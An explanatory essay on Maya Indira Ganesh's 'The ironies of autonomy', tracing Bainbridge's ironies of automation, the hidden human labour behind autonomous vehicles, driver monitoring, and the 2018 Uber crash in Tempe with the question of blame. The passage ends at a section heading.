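# Maya Indira Ganesh's "The ironies of autonomy": the people inside autonomous vehicles

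## What is the paper, and what did it take from "Ironies of Automation"?

*The ironies of autonomy* is a peer-reviewed article by Maya Indira Ganesh, a scholar of media and digital culture, published in 2020 in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. It is about autonomous vehicles, in which software does some or all of the driving. Most research on these vehicles dealt with making them safe and fitting them into existing cities. Ganesh asked instead what happens to people, and to their relations with machines, when data and algorithms take over driving. She argues that human work and attention move elsewhere rather than disappear. In The Good Robot's *Maya Indira Ganesh on the Myth of Autonomy* (2021), a podcast interview, she said the so-called autonomous vehicle "actually requires humans a great deal". Her title plays on Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper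 by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Ganesh has also set out her argument in a 2020 essay, the podcast, a 2025 book and a 2025 interview, and this account draws on those sources.

Ganesh was an activist before she studied cars. She spent her twenties in Delhi with feminist groups that supported women, children and queer people facing violence. From 2008 to 2017, she worked on gender justice, technology and freedom of expression with NGOs in India, Southeast Asia, Africa and Europe, according to *Maya Indira Ganesh*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment. Her doctorate at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, Germany, used the driverless car as its case. She submitted the thesis in 2021 and received the degree in March 2022. By then she was teaching at Cambridge, where she co-directed a master's course in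 AI ethics and society until July 2024, according to ai@cam's *Maya Indira Ganesh*. She is now an associate director of the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and her book on the subject, *Auto-Correct*, came out in March 2025. She told The Good Robot that hackers and digital security activists had taught her to ask who designed any device, why it works as it does, and whether its makers had her in mind.

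Vehicles vary greatly in how much of the driving their software does. The usual yardstick is a standard from the engineering body SAE International, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking. A Level 1 system assists continuously with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system with both. At these levels the person is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly, according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. The American road safety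 regulator's summary, in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, ranges from "you drive, you monitor" to "system drives, you ride".

In the SAE standard, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. The level also describes the role that the design gives a person, whatever that person is actually doing. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Decades before anyone sold such a car, Bainbridge asked whether people can perform the roles that designers give them.

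### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge worked at University College London. She presented the five-page paper at a conference in 1982 and published it the next year in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. Its timing was partly due to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems altogether. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, Barry Strauch counts Bainbridge among the researchers who explained why this would make matters worse. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". The main irony in her paper is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the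 human operator's contribution may be.

Bainbridge began with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate the role. But designers make errors too, and she thought these were a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, when something goes wrong, either takes over or calls someone more experienced.

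Taking over requires manual skill. In studies of process operators, experienced people moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners sent the output swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine control of how hard to push and when. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may therefore have become a beginner again.

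Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack those skills. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

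Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, chiefly Norman Mackworth's from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

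Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should be trusted. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". It is also a bad job, "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

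An invented example shows how these difficulties compound. Suppose an operator ran a chemical reactor by hand for ten years and has spent the past eight months watching a controller run it. A cooling pipe begins to clog. The controller opens the valve wider to compensate, so the temperature stays on target and the display looks normal until the valve can open no further. Then the temperature climbs and an alarm sounds. The operator switches to manual with a minute or two to spare and only a rough idea of what led to the problem. He brings in the backup cooling. A year ago he would have known how much to use and how long it would take to work. Now he uses too much and the temperature drops below target, then he cuts back and it shoots up again. He can't tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings, and each correction gives him more to do. Bainbridge argues that someone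 taking over in this situation needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but that automation has made him less skilled and busier.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge suggested ways to reduce the problems of automation rather than advising against it. She wanted alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", where somebody must notice a rare event quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault without showing it, like the one in the reactor, hides the trouble until it is beyond control. To keep skills alive, she suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but learning fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one.

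Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because daily work on them gives operators no practice.

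Bainbridge argued that whether a person can help depends on how quickly things fail. A plant that can stop simply and cheaply should shut itself down. Other processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to keep going, and a person can help if the system leaves several minutes to work out what is wrong. With less time, responses practised on a simulator may gain some time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge saw no role for the operator, even one who had been following closely. These failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Many emergencies on the road also last only seconds, and a car in moving traffic cannot always stop, so driving is close to the hardest cases she describes.

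Her last group of suggestions kept the person in control, with the computer helping by offering advice, catching mistakes, improving displays or taking on some of the workload. Her evidence was mixed. In one set of experiments, people managed a single control task better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator, overall performance was better with an autopilot. She also stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, or there will be the same kind of confusion as in a human team that hasn't settled who does what.

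### How later researchers have judged it

"Ironies of Automation" became a standard reference in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry's 1980 paper on cockpit automation, which had raised several of the same concerns, had 564 citations.

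Strauch's main evidence is a series of accidents that fit Bainbridge's predictions. In the closest match, the captain and staff captain of the cruise ship *Crown Princess* entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system, raised the limit on its steering to silence some alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate, who didn't know about these settings, saw the turns growing, switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. This is almost exactly the oscillating process Bainbridge described, although the mate had been on watch for only minutes. The accident supports her point about operators lacking knowledge of a system's current state, but it offers little evidence about skills that fade over months.

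Strauch also describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. The airline in the 2013 crash had discouraged even occasional manual flying, which Bainbridge had recommended. Strauch chose these cases to illustrate Bainbridge's argument, so they cannot show how common such failures are. He grants that flying became much safer over the same decades. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States around 1983, but when he wrote, the country's last fatal jet airliner crash was the one in 2013. Bainbridge's ironies are better read as an account of how automated systems fail than as an argument that automation has made systems more dangerous overall.

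Other reviewers agree that the problems have lasted. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable, and they added new ones from cloud computing. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied the idea to their own field, arguing that training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problems they should solve. They name one issue that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the "substitution principle", which is the assumption that a new device has only its intended effects, so a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything else. They think this generally fails where the parts of a system interact. In one of their examples, staff using a patient monitor for heart surgery had to relabel channels and rearrange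 the screen before every operation, which the designers had not foreseen.

Strauch's most useful observation about cars is that most of what researchers know about people and automation comes from pilots, ship's officers and plant operators, who have far more training than ordinary drivers. He cites a simulator study in which drivers of highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake for a vehicle cutting in than people driving manually. Drivers who had experience with the technology were also slow.

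### What Ganesh took from it

When Ganesh explained her title to The Good Robot, she singled out the irony that an operator must still be there to check an automatic system that is better than they are. She applied it to the person behind the wheel, who has to be relaxed and alert at the same time. She also borrowed the point about fading skills, comparing drivers to people who have used a calculator all their lives and can no longer add in their heads. In *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence* (2025), a conversation with Muravyov, she described the phrase "irony of autonomy" as "my way of historicizing these debates", since people are responding to automation today much as they did before.

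Ganesh also changed the subject by replacing "automation" with "autonomy". Bainbridge wrote about control-room operators who have a recognised job that designers have made nearly impossible to do well. Ganesh writes about machines that appear to act alone but depend on human bodies, minds and work. Bainbridge wrote for engineers and hoped for more ingenuity, whereas Ganesh told Muravyov that she does not think "we're meant to resolve this tension". The older research firmly supports her account of the person in the driver's seat. It covers the people abroad who label street images for the software much less well, because they are not waiting to take over from anything, so she needs a different kind of evidence for them.

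## Where does the human work go when a car is called autonomous?

Ganesh gave her clearest definition of the irony of autonomy in an essay for The Rockefeller Foundation's *AI+1* (2020), a collection on the future of artificial intelligence. She argued that human bodies and minds make a machine's autonomy possible, even though people usually take autonomy to mean that the machine is separate from human beings. Computer programs monitor and manage the people involved, she wrote, while those people keep up "the fantasy of machine autonomy". Five years later, she told Muravyov that pretending machines act alone is a "charade", since people know how entangled they are with machines.

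The essay also uses "ironies of autonomy" in a narrower sense. A driverless car is meant to free people to do other things, yet in several fatal crashes the person in the driving seat was doing something else and did not take back control. This is Bainbridge's monitoring problem in a car. Ganesh's wider definition shifts the focus from how well operators do their job to who does the work that makes a car look independent, and who gets watched. She also asks how calling a machine a driver affects people's idea of a human being.

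### Three views of the car

*What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?*, the opening chapter of Ganesh's 2025 book from ArtEZ Press, presents the driverless car as at once an imagined robot, a data infrastructure and an ordinary car. She calls these "cultural ontologies", meaning that each version has its own history, equipment and symbols. People who argue about driverless cars may have different versions in mind, and the human has a different place in each.

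The robot comes from science fiction and from the way companies talk. Ganesh's example is a set of tweets from December 2020 by John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He described both the human driver and his company's product, the Waymo Driver, as a mix of hardware and software. In this picture, the human has left the driving seat. Ganesh thinks the picture also gets human driving wrong, because it treats driving as a string of calculated decisions, when experienced drivers do most of it by habit and feel. The comparison is also commercially useful, because, as she told Muravyov, people are more forgiving of a machine that seems human.

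Seen as a data infrastructure, the car depends on the work of many people. Its "brain", as some companies call it, is a collection of sensors, detailed maps, cloud computing and software from many suppliers. Ganesh cites a 2017 chart by Comet Labs, a venture capital firm, that listed 263 companies working on the technology. People write the software, build the maps and label the pictures. Drivers contribute too, by supplying data from their trips that a company can share across its whole fleet.

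A driverless car still depends on roads, fuel, licences, insurance and traffic rules, as cars always have. The people involved therefore include passengers, pedestrians, planners and insurers. Ganesh notes that the industry expects to profit from entertaining passengers who have nothing to do, which also collects data about their tastes. Engineers have also imagined automating driving through the road instead of an electronic driver on board. In the late 1950s, the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin worked on an "autonomous highway" that would control the cars.

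### From camera image to label

Ganesh finds most of the hidden work in the data infrastructure. Suppose a car's camera records a cyclist partly behind a parked van. To a computer, the picture is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. Ganesh told The Good Robot that a car can sense its surroundings but needs people who know the world to make sense of them. So the developer sends the picture to a labelling company, where an annotator, often in another country, draws a box around the cyclist and picks "cyclist" from a list. The picture then goes into a library of other labelled pictures.

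In training, the software predicts what each picture contains. A program compares the predictions with the labels, then adjusts the software's internal numbers so that the next predictions are closer to the labels. After many rounds, the software can find a cyclist in a picture that nobody has labelled. On the road it does this in a fraction of a second, and the path-planning system slows the car or leaves the cyclist more room.

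Annotators do their work before the drive. In the podcast, Ganesh spoke of people tagging images and sending them back, which could wrongly suggest that somebody abroad interprets the street as the car moves along it. People do sometimes help a car during a trip, but that is a different job, called remote assistance.

Most of the evidence suggests that annotators' pay and conditions are poor. In *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026), Rani and Williams, two researchers at the International Labour Organization writing in their own names, describe surveys of data workers in India and Kenya from 2022–23. Indian workers earned about $3.90 an hour on online task platforms and $2.20 at outsourcing companies. Kenyan workers earned $1.10 at both. More than half of the Indian workers, and up to half of the Kenyans, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Over half of the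 outsourcing employees in India had no social security cover. The surveys include social media moderators and other data workers, so the figures are not specific to people who label images of streets.

More direct evidence comes from the Philippines. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, cites a 2025 report by the news site Equal Times on people who labelled data for Google's self-driving division through the American company Scale AI. The workers said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave. In The African's *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023), 34 of the 36 current and former Scale AI freelancers interviewed said the platform had delayed, cut or cancelled payments for finished tasks, though freelancers did sometimes earn more than the minimum wage. Scale AI says it is proud to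 pay a living wage. A Venezuelan annotator in Colombia told AFP (2025) that she and her colleagues are "like ghosts". She earns between five and 25 US cents a task.

Rani and Williams argue that low pay can also damage the product. Annotators who depend on bonuses put speed before accuracy, and their mistakes enter the training data, where they can compound, a problem researchers call a "data cascade". If a hurried annotator misses a cyclist behind a van, the model is trained as if no cyclist were there. This is plausible, but Rani and Williams don't measure how often it affects vehicles.

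Ganesh told The Good Robot that ordinary internet users label images for future driverless cars, unpaid, when they solve CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. These tests often ask the visitor to click on every picture that contains, say, a street light. She pointed out that the pictures nearly always show streets, never chairs or buttons. The subject of the pictures is weaker evidence than the reports about paid annotators, because pictures of street lights would be just as useful for digital maps.

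### Is this heteromation?

The information scientists Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the word "heteromation" for work of this kind, though their definition has shifted over time. According to *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, the 2014 paper that introduced the idea, automation tried to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, whereas heteromation pushes critical tasks onto end users as "indispensable mediators". A person solving a CAPTCHA fits this definition well, if the answers do train cars. A paid annotator fits less well, because annotators don't use the system for their own purposes.

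By 2017, the definition of heteromation emphasized money. Nardi and Ekbia (2017), in *Automation and Heteromation*, defined it as work that supports technological systems and businesses for little or no pay. Their examples include self-service checkouts, online reviews and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for about $2 an hour, by their figure. This definition covers the annotators, and Nemer and Sobral (2025) apply it to them and other low-paid workers behind AI in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*. The definition excludes well-paid engineers, no matter how much the car depends on them.

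Rani and Williams extend the word further, to any automated system that relies on a lot of often invisible human labour. That would cover most software. The 2017 definition is more useful because someone can check whether a company gets work it needs for very little.

Household robots show how easily people overlook this work. Ganesh owns a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which cannot cope with the layout and floors of her 1920s flat in Berlin. She writes that, like the driverless car, it works when the world around it changes to suit its limits. *On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015) draws on studies of households with Roombas, where the owners moved furniture, put up barriers and freed the machine when it got stuck. They do this unpaid, and few people would call it work.

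### How much of the work remains?

Developers can now avoid some hand labelling. When a program puts a cyclist behind a van in a simulated street, it also records the cyclist's position, so nobody has to label the cyclist. NVIDIA, which sells tools for this, says its simulations can generate realistic sensor data to train and test vehicles. Software can also suggest labels for real pictures, which a person then corrects.

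Even with these methods, thousands of people were helping the software to drive better in February 2026, according to Lee's Business Insider article *Behind robotaxis* (2026). The amount of labelling each car still needs is less clear. Rani and Williams do not measure the effect of automatic labelling, and their survey data are several years old, while the tools change quickly. The evidence supports Ganesh's claim that the cars rely on human labelling, but it does not show that they still rely on it as heavily as they did in 2020.

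Work that moves elsewhere can also shrink. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said that robotaxis are not eliminating human jobs, because people still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors. Fortune (2026) set her remarks beside a projection by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that putting 9 million autonomous vehicles on the road over 15 years would create more than 114,000 jobs in making, distributing and maintaining them, or roughly one job for every 79 vehicles. The figure leaves out labelling and remote assistance, and many of those vehicles would not be taxis, but a conventional taxi needs a driver for every hour it is on the road. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports research that found robotaxi services redistributing work across a different set of roles. This supports Ganesh on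 where the work goes, but it doesn't show that there will be as much of it.

### Watching the person who watches

The person in the driving seat is also studied. In the Rockefeller essay, Ganesh wrote that the loop between operator and machine has become a "spiral", because other machines now watch the operator. Her main example is affective computing, a field that tries to work out what people feel from their faces, posture and movements. The company Affectiva said its product could detect drivers' and passengers' moods from their faces and voices, and offered it as a way to deal with problems such as tiredness and road rage.

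Over about a year, Ganesh found 47 patents for inventions that register the emotional or psychological state of people in vehicles. One, from Japan, proposes to judge a driver's state of mind from how hard the driver presses the brake and turns the steering wheel. Another, from the United States, records driving behaviour through the car's diagnostic system and gives advice on saving fuel. Ganesh warned that a patent may only signal a company's intentions to customers and competitors. Her count shows commercial interest in monitoring drivers, but not how many cars do it or whether it works.

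She had good reason to doubt that some of it works. A scowl may mean anger, concentration or sun in the eyes. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed about a thousand studies on facial expressions and emotion and concluded that attempts to read people's inner states from facial movements alone, without regard to context, are "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity", however sophisticated the software.

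This criticism applies to only some of the monitoring that Ganesh describes. Neither of her two example patents relies on faces, and whether braking reveals a state of mind is a separate question. A camera that only checks whether the driver's eyes are open and on the road does not infer emotion. The safety argument for such a camera is strong because people cannot keep watching an uneventful scene for long. Ganesh makes a better point about the recordings. She expected monitoring to grow for insurance and liability as well as for safety, and footage that a company collects to keep drivers alert could later help it argue that a crash was the driver's fault.

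### Two meanings of autonomy

An engineer could accept all of this and still call the car autonomous. In SAE's terms, a Level 4 car that crosses a city on its own has done all the driving, no matter who labelled its training pictures. Human drivers also rely on the people who taught them and the people who built and marked the roads, but nobody says that those people are driving. Human help during a trip would be a more serious challenge to the engineer's claim than human work done in training.

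Ekbia and colleagues criticize the word "autonomous", but they call PARO, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia, "technically autonomous". It responds to touch and sound without anyone operating it. Yet a study in an American nursing home found that patients often ignored the seal until staff or other patients drew them in, so its benefits depended on the people around it.

Ganesh would not dispute the comparison with human drivers, since she told The Good Robot that she doesn't think humans are autonomous at all and that people transfer a myth about the independent driver to the car. Anyone who drives in glasses already sees the road through a device that somebody else made. She considers autonomy a powerful political idea when it means self-determination, but she objects to autonomy as "separateness", the idea of a car that operates without depending on anyone. She thinks this idea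 affects where people look for responsibility. After a fatal crash, they focus on the last split second, although the system also depends on datasets and on the badly paid people who labelled them.

This argument is a good reply to advertising and careless news reports, but it is less effective against engineers, who can use the word "autonomous" without implying separateness. If neither people nor cars are autonomous, the word can no longer distinguish a car that needs a driver from one that doesn't, and passengers, regulators and taxi drivers need that distinction.

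The comparison with driving instructors also shows that Ganesh is making two separate complaints, one about whether the car is autonomous and the other about how the people behind it are treated. Instructors and annotators both finish their work before the journey starts, but the learner knows the instructor, while the annotator is anonymous and often poorly paid. Rani and Williams propose that transport regulators should require a certificate showing that the people who labelled a vehicle's data had proper training, fair pay and decent conditions. Such a rule would address much of what Ganesh says the word "autonomous" hides, without changing how much the car drives itself.

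## Why are safety drivers asked to watch, and blamed when they fail?

A safety driver is employed to sit in a test vehicle, watch the automated system and take over when it fails. Ganesh told The Good Robot that this relaxed but alert person has to "leap back into control" when something goes wrong and interpret whatever the car could not. She said many crashes had happened in the delay before the person took over.

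In 2018, Uber's self-driving division required its operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake while the software drove, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They could drive for up to 10 hours but had to take a break after at most four and a half. Uber recommended a break every two and a half hours, which is five times as long as people can effectively watch a scene where little happens. City streets are usually busier than that, but the driver still has little to do.

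The NTSB reviewed research on people monitoring automated systems, including simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and concluded that humans are "very poor at this task". People are worse at noticing failures when a system seldom fails, so better software makes the safety driver less reliable, at least until the software needs no supervision. Little of this research involved cars, but the NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

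Trained professionals can fail to take over from automation even when they have minutes to do it, and a safety driver in city traffic has only a few seconds. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Pilots learn early to recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. More than a minute later, the pilots still had over 30,000 feet to recover, but they never understood what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying.

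### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was the only person in a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

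| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
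| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and recent positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly encountered people crossing this way. The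 company even trained operators for it, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it waited so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not warn the operator when the pause began. If braking within the software's limit could not prevent the crash when the pause ended, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

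Vasquez got a fifth of a second's warning. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. That response time is a single observation from a calmer moment, but it suggests that the final alert came too late to be useful. In Ganesh's account of a handover, the car alerts the driver when it can't cope, but Uber's design relied on Vasquez to notice the danger without an alert.

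Ganesh's essay for The Rockefeller Foundation repeats three figures from the investigation: Vasquez spent 34 percent of her time looking at her phone, glanced at it 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The numbers are correct, and the 34 percent covers the 31.5 minutes when the car was moving on public roads. But investigators measured how often she looked towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone before setting off. The phone itself was out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her, partly because records showed her account streaming a television programme throughout the drive.

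Vasquez disputed this. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems, but its data showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023).

### What Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the British organisation Thatcham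 Research also recreated the crash on a track with a standard Volvo XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one in autumn 2017. Previously, one operator watched the road and the other recorded what the software did. Giving both tasks to the driver allowed Uber to run more cars. Vasquez had begun training as the second operator, and switched to working alone that October. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder for Vasquez to watch television.

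Supervisors could check footage from the driver-facing camera, but they seldom did unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The official penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

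The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

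Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. In May, Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off. When tests resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, each car had two operators again and a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had also removed the braking pause. It could now leave Volvo's emergency braking on, because it had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take precedence. The technical problems that led Uber to switch off Volvo's braking were real, but engineers solved them within nine months once the company made it a priority.

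Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Uber had in fact given her the second operator's job as well, but nothing on the tablet needed her attention when the car hit Herzberg.

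### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by directing blame at the nearest human operator. One of her main examples is Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident that prompted calls to remove operators. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks, but the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water. Operators inferred it from another tank and got it wrong because that tank stayed full.

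Elish does not think that a moral crumple zone forms after every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and reporters blamed the machine. The technicians could not have known that it was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when reporters and officials have to explain it before investigators have finished.

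The Tempe crash fits that description. News sites and television stations repeatedly played the clip of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and coverage soon focused on her as the cause. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible. All this happened long before the NTSB explained the braking pause. Elish, also writing before the final report, questioned whether anyone should have been given Vasquez's role at all.

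The NTSB's work fits the concept less well. Of its 19 findings, two deal mainly with Vasquez's attention and 11 with Uber's software or management, although in three of those 11 the board credits improvements made after the crash. These counts show little about how much each finding mattered, but an investigation that protected the technology at the operator's expense would look very different. The board says it does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Still, the board ranked one probable cause above several contributing factors, and news reports of the guilty plea repeated that ranking.

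The concept also requires the person to have had limited control, and this is the weakest part of the case for Vasquez. She couldn't change the braking rules or bring back her colleague, but she could have pressed the brake at any time. Investigators found that from the moment the sensors detected Herzberg, Vasquez had a clear view of her and enough street light to see her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

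### Personal failing or predictable result?

The case against Vasquez is strong. Her account was streaming a television programme before she left the depot, and she was looking down and handling something in the console before she reached a public road. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. People in the vigilance studies failed even though they were trying to watch, which is different. Vasquez knew that the rules banned phones, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes and had had time for seven hours' sleep the night before. Many people have boring jobs on which lives depend, and most would accept that watching television at work is their own fault.

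An employer has to plan for what its workers will do, including breaking the rules. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each uneventful trip made watching seem less necessary. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, although it seldom checked. The company couldn't know who would be looking down on a given night, but it had good reason to expect that somebody would. Yet it made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency while removing most of what could have compensated for an inattentive one. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought that management had grown complacent too, deciding it no longer needed the second person because the cars seemed to be doing so well.

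The official findings support both arguments. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognised that risk. It based the first finding on research about people in general, which cannot show why one person chose to stream a programme. The evidence is firmer that an attentive driver would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, and that the emergency braking Uber had switched off probably would have too. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but Uber's decisions exposed her and everyone else on those roads to the risk that a common lapse would kill someone.

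This partly supports Ganesh's complaint that people focus on the moment of the crash when they assign accountability. Her claim to The Good Robot that this doesn't happen with other kinds of car crashes is doubtful. Landsberg wrote that driver error typically accounts for more than 90 percent of all crashes, and police and insurers handling ordinary collisions also concentrate on what each driver did. Automation makes focusing on that moment more misleading, because the developer makes more of the decisions that matter, often months earlier.

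### When a jury blames the manufacturer

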